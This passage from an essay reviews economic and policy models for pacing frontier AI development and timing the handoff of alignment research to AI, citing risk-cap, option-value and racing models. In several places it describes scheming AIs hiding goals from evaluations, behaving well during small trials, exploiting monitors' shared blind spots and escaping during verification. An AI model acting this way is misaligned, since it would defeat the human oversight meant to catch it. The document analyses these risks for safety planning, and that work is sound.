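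Using AIs as monitors could make test results more correlated. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring typically involves one frontier AI agent reviewing the actions and reasoning of another. If both come from similar training, they may share blind spots, and the same monitor could miss the same problem in every one of a thousand reviews.

Another approach is to test whether a model can scheme at all. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, measures whether a model can work out and use facts about its own deployment, and whether it can reason its way around oversight. A model that can't do these things very likely can't scheme successfully, so the developer doesn't need to infer its goals from its good behaviour. This works well for deciding whether to use a weak model under supervision. It is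 unlikely to be enough to decide whether to hand over alignment research, because AIs that can run that research will almost certainly understand oversight and their own situation. The developer would also need to be sure the model was trying its best on the test.

The most direct way to estimate a detection rate is to deliberately train hidden goals into some models and see how many the tests find. Pistillo and colleagues cite the discouraging finding that standard evaluations failed to tell such models from production ones. Small samples also make the estimate imprecise. If a developer plants hidden goals in 20 models and a month of testing catches two of them, the best estimate of the monthly detection rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. In the example with a 20% prior, twelve clean months would leave a risk of about 18% if the true rate is at the bottom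 of that range and 0.3% if it is at the top.

When a test's detection rate is uncertain, using the average rate understates the risk. If the test is equally likely to catch 20% of schemers a month or none at all, its average detection rate is 10%, but twelve months without a detection leave a risk of 11.8%, compared with 6.6% if the rate were known to be 10%. Planted goals may also be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training, in which case even a large sample of planted goals would overstate the detection rate.

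## Gan's model: a risk limit and a deadline when safety productivity is unknown

The models so far assume that the developer knows how fast safety work lowers the risk. Even in Bostrom's testing model, where the developer doesn't know the starting risk, the risk falls on a known schedule. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, drops this assumption in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The unknown is safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the danger from current and later models. A regulator wants to promise that the danger will never exceed a monthly limit and that development won't fall too far behind schedule. Gan works out how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

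### The proposals behind the model

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US alone. The government could order a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. It could set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could stop companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors estimate that risk.

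The post also gives numbers "for the sake of example". At full speed, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover. The risk cap lowers this risk to about 40%. The US leads China by four to eight months, but China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms.

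In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how much safer a given amount of extra time would make AI, and Gan's model shows that this matters a great deal.

### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

At full speed, the lab in the model uses 45% of its computing power for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. Capability rises slowly for about a year and then very quickly, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

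Danger comes from two sources. State hazard, like Binder's state risk, comes from existing models and builds up each month they remain in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how long that takes. Slowing down by itself therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it makes the lab safer only if the extra time produces enough safety research to outweigh the added state hazard.

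The total hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is capability, h is state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves both kinds of hazard. In the main version of the model, safety knowledge keeps its full value as models get stronger.

When safety research gets its usual 5% of computing power, a month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan calls this the fitted productivity because it comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's example. Putting all computing power into safety research multiplies its share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns.

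### Why a tight limit needs a minimum learning time

The regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also requires the lab to reach every capability level no more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the lab at any level, so the 18-month path can take at most 30 months. The proof that these two requirements may conflict has four steps.

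1. The final model must satisfy the cap. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. The lab therefore needs a stock of knowledge of at least ln 57, or 4.05, which is about 5.8 halvings.
2. Knowledge can't grow faster than it does when all computing power goes into safety research. At the fitted productivity that is 0.236 a month, so each halving takes 2.9 months.
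3. Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives a minimum learning time of 17.2 months.
4. If research is only *a* times as productive as the fitted value, the minimum becomes 17.2/*a* months. This fits into 30 months only if *a* is at least 0.57.

Pausing, slowing down or changing the order of the work can't get around this limit, because the lab still has to produce the knowledge. A regulator that can't rule out productivity below 0.57 shouldn't promise both this cap and this deadline.

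Even a productivity of 0.57 might not be enough, because a lab that spent all 30 months and all its computing power on safety would never develop the final model. The proof also leaves out step hazard.

### Learning first, then repeating the path

Gan then looks for a policy that works. In "learn-then-replay", the lab puts everything into safety research for 12 months while capability is held constant, then follows the original 18-month path a year late.

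The lab can do this because its computing power grows. After a year it has four times as much, so the capability research that would have taken 50% of its computing power now takes 12.5%, leaving 87.5% for safety research while development continues. The policy meets both the risk limit and the deadline if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy can meet both.

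At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with about 88% at full speed, calculated from Gan's formulas. At the fitted productivity, the risks are 2% with learn-then-replay and 75% at full speed.

Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, and they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The percentage is low because computing power and model quality keep rising, so most of the five-year value comes near the end. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the lab can follow a version with smaller losses, in which it learns for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years, and the remaining risk is 8%.

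These figures are based on the assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the lab does. A company with no customers for two and a half years would probably struggle to pay for that growth, and without it the later development path would take up much more of the company's computing power.

### When a later pause is better

Learning first isn't always best. Bostrom expects safety work to go faster once the real system exists, and early findings may not apply to stronger models. To compare dates, Gan first calculates how much hazard a month's pause saves:

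m × A − w.

Here m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of waiting. At the start, with the usual safety share, the value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative after 15.9 months. By then the current model is already dangerous and little of the development path is left to make safer. The calculation resembles Binder's comparison of safety gained with exposure while waiting, but it covers a whole development path instead of a single launch.

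This formula assumes that knowledge keeps its value. More generally, a later pause is better if the extra protection it provides afterwards exceeds the protection lost by not pausing earlier plus any increase in hazard during the pause. The table applies this condition to a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the pause starts now | Risk at the best date |
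|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even if later research is three times as productive, waiting is justified only if early knowledge also fades, and then waiting nine months lowers the risk by only three percentage points. Gan's model supports a late pause less strongly than Bostrom's does, partly because each stronger AI system in Gan's model is dangerous as soon as it exists, while in Bostrom's the danger comes only at launch.

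The cap can also rule out the best date. In the last case in the table, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the cap of 0.0492. If the regulator loosens the cap to 0.15, the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. With an earlier start, the lab would learn too little of lasting value, and with a later one, it would already have broken the cap.

### When safety research is weak

A cap on risk fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares of computing power fix the delay and let the danger vary. The difference matters most when safety research turns out to be less productive than the regulator hoped. At half the fitted productivity, a lab that slows down just enough to satisfy the cap uses 25 months of its lead instead of 12, and at a quarter it uses 52.

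At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the cap raises the total risk by 20 percentage points compared with full speed, because the lower hazard lasts for many more months. Minimum shares lower the risk by 15 points and still meet the deadline. For this comparison, Gan rescales the danger so that the full-speed risk stays at 75%, and the result depends partly on this rescaling. At half the fitted productivity, the cap raises the risk by 6.6 points with rescaling but lowers it by 5.4 points without it. The lab misses the deadline in both cases.

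If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5 points, because the lab spends longer with every model. Requiring the lab to do its research with 21-month-old models raises it by 17 points. An early 12-month pause still lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because the lab resumes with more computing power and moves through the dangerous levels faster. The model doesn't include any added danger from catching up quickly, which could cancel this benefit.

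Some writers at the AI Futures Project oppose relying on risk assessments for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies could continue risky development with official approval. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and devote at most 15% of it to capability research. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover. Gan's results give another reason to prefer limits on computing power, because the dates of these limits stay fixed even if safety research makes less progress than hoped.

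### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, will now start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to alignment and related projects.

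In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable but wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks without pretraining probably delays dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

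Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Both delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

However, the employees who moved to alignment can do useful work even if capabilities arrive on almost the same date, so the length of the delay doesn't measure how much safer the next model will be. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that takes computing power from customers for safety research. In this model, doing most of the extra research early lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capabilities.

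### How much depends on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75% and 40% risks and the one-year deadline are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which says it is highly uncertain about them. Gan calls the results a scenario rather than an estimate.

To fit the productivity of safety research, Gan further assumes that the fall in risk from 75% to 40% comes from a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power. But the project attributed that fall to a risk cap, so the fitted productivity relies on a guess about a different policy from the one Gan used to calculate it. Gan also chose the cap so that meeting it would use exactly 12 months of lead at that productivity.

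This choice makes one of the sensitivity checks less reassuring than it looks. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, 10% or 5%, the required productivities stay at 0.57 and 0.69 because Gan also tightens the cap in the same proportion. If the full-speed risk were 25% and the regulator kept the original cap, the 0.57 would fall to about 0.35.

Other changes matter more. If half of early safety knowledge no longer helps by the end, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity instead of 0.69. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the required productivities fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learn-then-replay loses 43% of five-year service value because customers receive nothing for four of the five years.

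Gan's model represents the rival only as a deadline, so the rival doesn't speed up, slow down or respond to an offer, as a strategic rival might. The length of the deadline is also disputed. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main US advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. The next table uses Gan's formulas to show the results for other leads, keeping the cap at 0.0492.

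| Lead | Productivity that any policy needs | Productivity that learn-then-replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 6 months | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With a three-month lead, learn-then-replay fails even at the fitted productivity.

### Measuring safety productivity before a handoff

According to Gan, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. The Anthropic study of automated researchers suggests that AI can speed up some safety research, but there is no obvious way to convert better scores on ten known failures into a lower chance of catastrophe.

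The measurement would also have to be quite precise. At the usual share of computing power, safety work removes 8.3% of later hazard each month if its productivity is the fitted value, 5.8% if it is 0.69, and 4.8% if it is 0.57. A regulator would have to tell these rates apart without having seen the catastrophe.

A developer planning a handoff has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Suppose the risk at handoff is p0 today and the developer wants to lower it to a target p* within L months. The rate of risk reduction must then be at least

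r = ln(p0/p*)/L.

In the earlier handoff example, the risk started at 40% and the best time to hand off was when it reached 13%. To reach 13% in six months, the risk has to fall at a rate of about 19% a month. If the AIs need three of those months after the handoff to finish the job, the required rate doubles to 37%. A developer that can't rule out a rate of 10% shouldn't promise to reach 13% in either case, because at that rate the risk would still be 22% after six months.

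Gan's main scenario also ends too early to describe a handoff. It assumes no further danger once AI outperforms top experts, because people still control it and can use it to align its successors. In a handoff, people stop checking the AIs' work at about that point, so much of the danger may come later. Gan tests a version in which state hazard continues but falls as safety research goes on. In that version, the cap lowers total risk by 52 percentage points instead of 11, because knowledge gained during the delay also reduces risk afterwards.

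State hazard also affects the wait before a handoff. A developer that spends months verifying a capable system has to keep it running, and the system could escape or cause a catastrophe meanwhile. Adding all of this danger to the outside hazard, λ, would overstate the risk of waiting. If the system is a schemer that would have caused a catastrophe after the handoff anyway, and it does so during verification instead, the developer loses only the chance to catch it first.

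## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

A developer that postpones a handoff can still make it later, but once scheming AIs control the research, people may be unable to take it back. Waiting therefore has extra value if the developer might learn something in the meantime. Economists call this option value, and they first worked it out for decisions about clearing forests and building factories.

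### Forests, factories and option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will later value it. The owner can develop the land next year instead, but can't restore it after developing it. Suppose that from next year on, development will turn out to be worth D and preservation P. If the owner will know both values by then, land left alone this year will be worth E[max(D, P)], where E means the average over everything the owner might learn. An owner who plans with averages alone counts it as worth only max(E[D], E[P]). The difference,

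E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

is the option value. It is never negative, because an owner who learns the values can always ignore them and do what the averages recommend.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied plans for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

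Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the company should wait. If it had to build now or never, it should build. It should also build now if the factory cost less than $642, because losing a year of sales would then outweigh the chance to avoid a bad investment.

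Traeger (2014) showed in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the environmental and business versions of option value measure different things. Fisher (1997) had argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that they are formally equivalent. The environmental version, from Arrow and Fisher, is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait, while the business version, from Dixit and Pindyck, is the net gain from waiting. In the factory example, a company that waited a year and learned nothing would expect $273. Learning the price raises this by $114, but waiting itself costs $27, so the net gain is $86. A developer deciding when to hand off needs the net figure, because it might learn something valuable and still lose more by waiting.

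The net gain from waiting can be large. According to *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), a company facing fluctuating costs and benefits may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs, even under ordinary assumptions. But Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when a company can't wait long or when delay is expensive, for example because a competitor may enter the market.

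### A two-period handoff

The same reasoning applies to an invented example in which a developer can hand off now or later. A good handoff is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. An immediate handoff succeeds with probability 0.8. If the developer waits, there is a 5% chance of an outside catastrophe, but otherwise the developer learns for certain whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the developer can use a fallback worth 0.4, such as slower research under close human supervision.

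| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hand off now, with no way back | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.95 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) | 0.836 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Hand off now, if people can undo a bad handoff | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.88 |

Waiting is better than an irreversible handoff now, but only by 0.036. Learning adds 0.076 to the value of waiting, and the 5% risk of an outside catastrophe subtracts 0.04. If people can undo a bad handoff, the developer should hand off now, because it will learn the truth from the handoff itself without first running that risk.

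More generally, let p be the risk at handoff, f the value of the fallback and h the chance of an outside catastrophe during the wait. Waiting for a perfect answer pays if

h < pf/(1 − p + pf).

With the numbers above, the limit is 9.1%. If the fallback were worth less than 0.21, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even at 5%, because the developer would gain too little from discovering that its system was unsafe.

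The developer also needs a fairly good test. A test that never rejects a safe system must catch at least 53% of unsafe ones to justify the wait. False alarms can also remove the benefit of waiting. If the test catches 80% of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 0.821. If it also rejects 5% of safe systems, the value falls to 0.798, slightly less than handing off now.

People might be able to undo some bad handoffs but not others. If they have more than a 45% chance of noticing a bad handoff and recovering from it in time, handing off now is better than waiting for a perfect answer. A chance that high is more realistic if the AI is incompetent than if it is scheming.

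### Adopting a technology while its harms are unknown

Handing over research in stages is more like an economy gradually adopting a new technology than building a single factory. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that speeds up economic growth but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that already use the technology can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it would do the least harm, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely.

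In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster lies ahead is 20%, and if there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average. It would cause yearly damage of one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises annual growth by 1.8 points.

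The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and more of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little. Under the paper's formula, the faster-growing technology should get its first users sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but by year 30 only 14% of sectors should be using it, compared with 29% for the slower-growing one. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

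These long delays depend on the assumption that people will learn about the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology. But leaving an AI system untested doesn't help anyone understand it better. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the benefits will still be available after the delay, whereas a developer with a six-month lead may lose them. Their advice about the order of adoption applies better to AI. It suggests deferring to AIs first on tasks where a hidden failure would do little damage, as in task-by-task deference.

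In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in final form in 2025), Gans examines what happens if people learn about AI's harms by using it. The more people use AI in the first of two periods, the more likely they are to discover any harm before the second. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which research reveals harms at a rate that doesn't depend on use. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

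| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt sooner | Optimists slow down; some pessimists try a little |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

For example, suppose that each period of full adoption brings a benefit of 1, that AI causes damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%. If people learn from use and can reverse adoption, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm, because they can stop in the second period. If they can't reverse it, they should adopt only about 69% of the way when the chance of harm is 20%, and about 42% of the way when it is 28%. At 30%, they shouldn't adopt at all. These figures come from solving the model directly, because two formulas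 in the 2024 version contain algebra mistakes.

Gans's model favours an early partial handoff if the main danger is incompetence. A developer could let AIs run a few projects unchecked and audit the results afterwards. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend a similar procedure for releasing AI to the public. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, and uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

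Gans assumes that greater use makes harm more likely to show up in time, but a scheming AI could prevent this by behaving well throughout a small trial. Gans also notes that lab learning works best when the process being studied stays the same in real use, but evaluation awareness makes that less likely.

Gans also recommends funding several approaches to AI at once, so that regulators have something to switch to if the leading one proves harmful. In the two-period example, this would raise the value of the fallback. Before a handoff, a developer could keep an older, better-understood model available and make sure enough people still know how to do the research.

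### Speed limits that change with the evidence

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn by waiting, while Gans compares learning by use with learning in the lab. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use and by waiting in one model and adds a conflict of interest. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date and can't scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator about the dangers, and it cares less about harms, or more about gains, than society does.

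Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level the regulator would choose if it were in control, and moves the cap as evidence arrives. The firm can stay as far below the cap as it likes without a penalty. This policy gives the best guaranteed result for society, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours taking risks.

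To see why, suppose a further step brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 4 if it is harmful, while the firm gains 1 or loses 1. Society should want the step only if the chance of harm is below 20%, but the firm wants it whenever the chance is below 50%. If the firm stops before the cap, it must have learned that the chance of harm is above 50%, and society would want it to stop too. The full proof also covers a firm that holds back because it expects to learn more later. The worst case for the regulator is a firm that knows no more than the regulator does, and then the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path.

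If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is also the only policy offering this guarantee which the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so it is more credible than a promise the regulator would want to break. By contrast, Gan's regulator has to promise a risk limit and a deadline before it knows how productive safety research will be.

The result still holds if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it. In a handoff, the limit could apply to the share of research that AIs do without human checks. The limit might start at a few low-stakes projects and rise as audits find no problems.

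Koh and Sanguanmoo's result depends on the firm always being more willing than society to go ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to increase capabilities too quickly but hand off too late. A speed limit could help with the first mistake, but it can't make a company hand off sooner. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also has only one firm, so it leaves out the possibility that slowing one firm gives an advantage to a more reckless one.

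### When waiting can't be undone either

Option value usually favours waiting because the models assume that the decision-maker can still act later, but delay can also destroy options. The OECD notes that the costs of an environmental policy may be as irreversible as the benefits it protects. A government that requires equipment with only one possible use can't recover the money if the equipment proves unnecessary, so irreversibility can count against environmental protection as well as for it.

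A developer that waits to hand off may lose its lead, and it can't get those months back. Suppose that in the two-period example, waiting leaves the AIs less time to finish their work, so a good handoff is worth only 0.9 instead of 1. Waiting to learn the truth is then worth

0.95 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.76,

compared with 0.80 for handing off now. The developer should wait only if the lost time lowers the value of a good handoff by less than about 5%. With a lead of a few months, the loss could easily be greater.

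A catastrophe caused by a rival is just as final as one caused by the developer's own AIs. If the chance of such a catastrophe during the wait rose from 5% to 10%, waiting would be worth 0.792 even without any other loss of lead, so handing off now would be better. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify delaying a handoff. The developer also has to consider which options it would lose by waiting, such as handing off at the minimum capability.

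### Early and late catastrophes

The earlier example of a company dividing its lead between checking and AI work left out the chance of a rescue, which an early catastrophe would eliminate. Governments might agree to slow down, the rival might run into technical trouble, or researchers might find a much better way to detect scheming. If the chance of rescue is 5% a month, a handoff that causes a catastrophe five months before the deadline removes a 22% chance of rescue.

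To add rescues to that example, let s be the monthly rate at which one might arrive, and suppose that a rescue removes the outside danger and any need for a hurried handoff. If the company has a lead of L months and checks for T of them, the total risk, from scheming and then from outside, is

R(T) = e^(−sT) × 0.3·e^(−0.4T) + e^(−sL) × 0.8·e^(−0.6(L−T)).

A rescue prevents a bad handoff only if it arrives before the handoff, but it can remove the outside danger at any time before the deadline, which favours waiting. With a six-month lead and a rescue rate of 5% a month, the best checking time rises from 2.2 months to 2.5, and the total risk falls from 21% to 17%. At 20% a month, the best checking time is 3.2 months and the total risk is 9%.

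Rescues matter most to a company that would otherwise take a desperate gamble. If such a company has a two-month lead and no chance of rescue, it should hand off at once. At a rescue rate of 20% a month, it should spend about two weeks checking first. At 5% a month, it should check for only about a day, so a faint hope of rescue doesn't justify much delay.

The rescue rate may also depend on the handoff. An early handoff could make a rescue more likely if the AIs are trustworthy, because they could help governments reach an agreement or find technical solutions that people would miss. But if the company catches its system scheming before the handoff, the evidence might persuade governments and rivals to slow down. A company that hands off early could lose the chance to produce that evidence while people can still act on it.

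## Rivals who may act first

While a developer keeps checking its AIs, a rival may hand off first, and that handoff may go well or badly. Binder's model omits rival handoffs that go well, because its outside hazard covers only catastrophes. A simple extension includes them by giving the rival a fixed chance of acting each month. In racing models, the rival can also respond to what the developer does.

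### A fixed chance of being overtaken

Suppose a rival acts at rate λ and its handoff ends in catastrophe with probability d. Here λ is the rate at which the rival acts, so the outside hazard is λd. Suppose also that the developer cares only about avoiding catastrophe, so a safe handoff by the rival is as good as its own. If the developer plans to hand off at time t, the chance of a good outcome is

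W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t)) + (1 − e^(−λt)) × (1 − d).

The first term covers the cases in which the developer acts first, and the second those in which the rival does. A little more waiting lowers the developer's own risk at the rate rp. At the rate λ, it also swaps a handoff with risk p for one with risk d. Waiting pays as long as

rp > λ(d − p),

so the developer should hand off when

p = λd/(λ + r).

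The table uses the earlier starting risk of 40%, falling at 20% a month, with a rival that acts at a rate of 6% a month.

| Chance that the rival's handoff is a catastrophe, d | Risk at the developer's handoff | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23.1% | 2.8 months | 65% |
| 50% | 11.5% | 6.2 months | 76% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 10.8 months | 88% |

The middle row has the same 3% monthly outside hazard as the earlier handoff example, where the best wait was 5.6 months. The best wait is longer here because half of the rival's handoffs go well, and a successful rival handoff removes the risk of the developer's own handoff.

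A developer with a low opinion of its rivals spends less time checking its own AIs. If two developers each believe that the other is certain to cause a catastrophe, both will plan to hand off at a 23% risk, so each will have overestimated the other's risk. If a rival's true risk is 20% but the developer assumes 100%, the chance of a good outcome falls from 88% to 77%. Assuming 20% when the true risk is 100% is slightly worse, lowering the chance from 65% to 50%.

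If the developer expects the rival to be as safe as itself at every date, d equals p and being overtaken does not lower the expected value. In this model, a developer hurries only if it distrusts the rival or wants to win. A developer that wants to win values the rival's success at only a share s of its own, so d is replaced by 1 − s(1 − d). With d = 20%, lowering s from 100% to 50% shortens the best wait from 10.8 months to 5.3. With s = 0, the best wait is 2.8 months, the same as if the rival were certain to cause a catastrophe.

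### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two countries that both want to win a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than a handoff of research. Tan, a finance researcher, first released the paper in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*. In the model, the chance that deployment is safe after τ months of safety research is 1 − e^(−rτ). The risk therefore falls exponentially, as in Binder's model, but starts at 100%.

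Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, D the loss each country suffers in a catastrophe, and S the share of V that goes to the country that doesn't deploy. The expected payoffs are

- for the country that deploys first: (1 − S)(1 − p)V − pD − I;
- for the other country: S(1 − p)V − pD.

The catastrophe term, pD, is the same in both lines and cancels when a country compares them. Each country prefers to be first as soon as

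(1 − 2S)(1 − p)V > I,

however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if

(1 − S)(1 − p)V > I + pD.

The "suicide region" is the range in which the first condition holds and the second doesn't, so both countries rush to deploy even though each expects a loss.

In an example with invented numbers, V = 100, I = 10, D = 500 and S = 0, and the risk falls at 20% a month. After about two weeks, when the risk is still 90%, each country would rather deploy first than let the other do so, but deployment doesn't break even until month 9.5, when the risk is 15%. If one country deploys in month six, it expects −91 and the other expects −151. A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region, since doubling D delays the break-even date to month 12.5 but doesn't change when the rush starts.

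Distrust adds to the pressure to be first. If each country thinks its own AGI is safer than the other's, the advantage of being first grows by D times the difference in risk, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In month six, believing that the other country's risk is 40% instead of 30% raises this advantage from 60 to 110. D now affects the decision, and a larger D favours rushing, so the countries most afraid of a catastrophe have the most reason to rush. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster wouldn't stop the race by itself and might speed it up.

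The cancellation depends on someone deploying anyway. If both countries hold back in month six, neither loses anything. If the other country deploys regardless with probability q, holding back is worth −151q, which is better than −91 when q is below 60%. Doubling D raises this limit to 80%, so a worse catastrophe does deter a country that thinks the other might also hold back. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while in a race already under way each side should expect the other to accelerate. That may be true of the US and China, but it is an assumption about q, not a result of the model.

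Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment, and the paper leaves the optimal time to deploy and the value of waiting to future research. In the example, a country without a rival would do better to wait past month 9.5, since its payoff keeps rising as the risk falls. Tan also takes the speed of safety research as given and assumes it is the same for both sides.

The weakest assumption for a handoff is that the winner takes everything. *Against racing to AGI* casts doubt on whether even the winner of the race to AGI could completely dominate the losers. A developer wins even less at the moment it hands off alignment research, because its AIs still have most of the work to do. If the second country in the example kept 40% of the value, the rush would begin after 3.5 months instead of two weeks.

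### How much safety competitors give up

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman proposed an earlier racing model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level once, from 0 to 1, and this level is the probability that its AI is safe. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If its AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If its AI is unsafe, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

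When two teams know each other's capabilities, a leader ahead by Δ can sustain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of safety is 30% at maximum enmity (e = 1), 60% at e = 0.5, and 100% when e is 0.3 or less. More teams can also increase the danger, and so can more information, since a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

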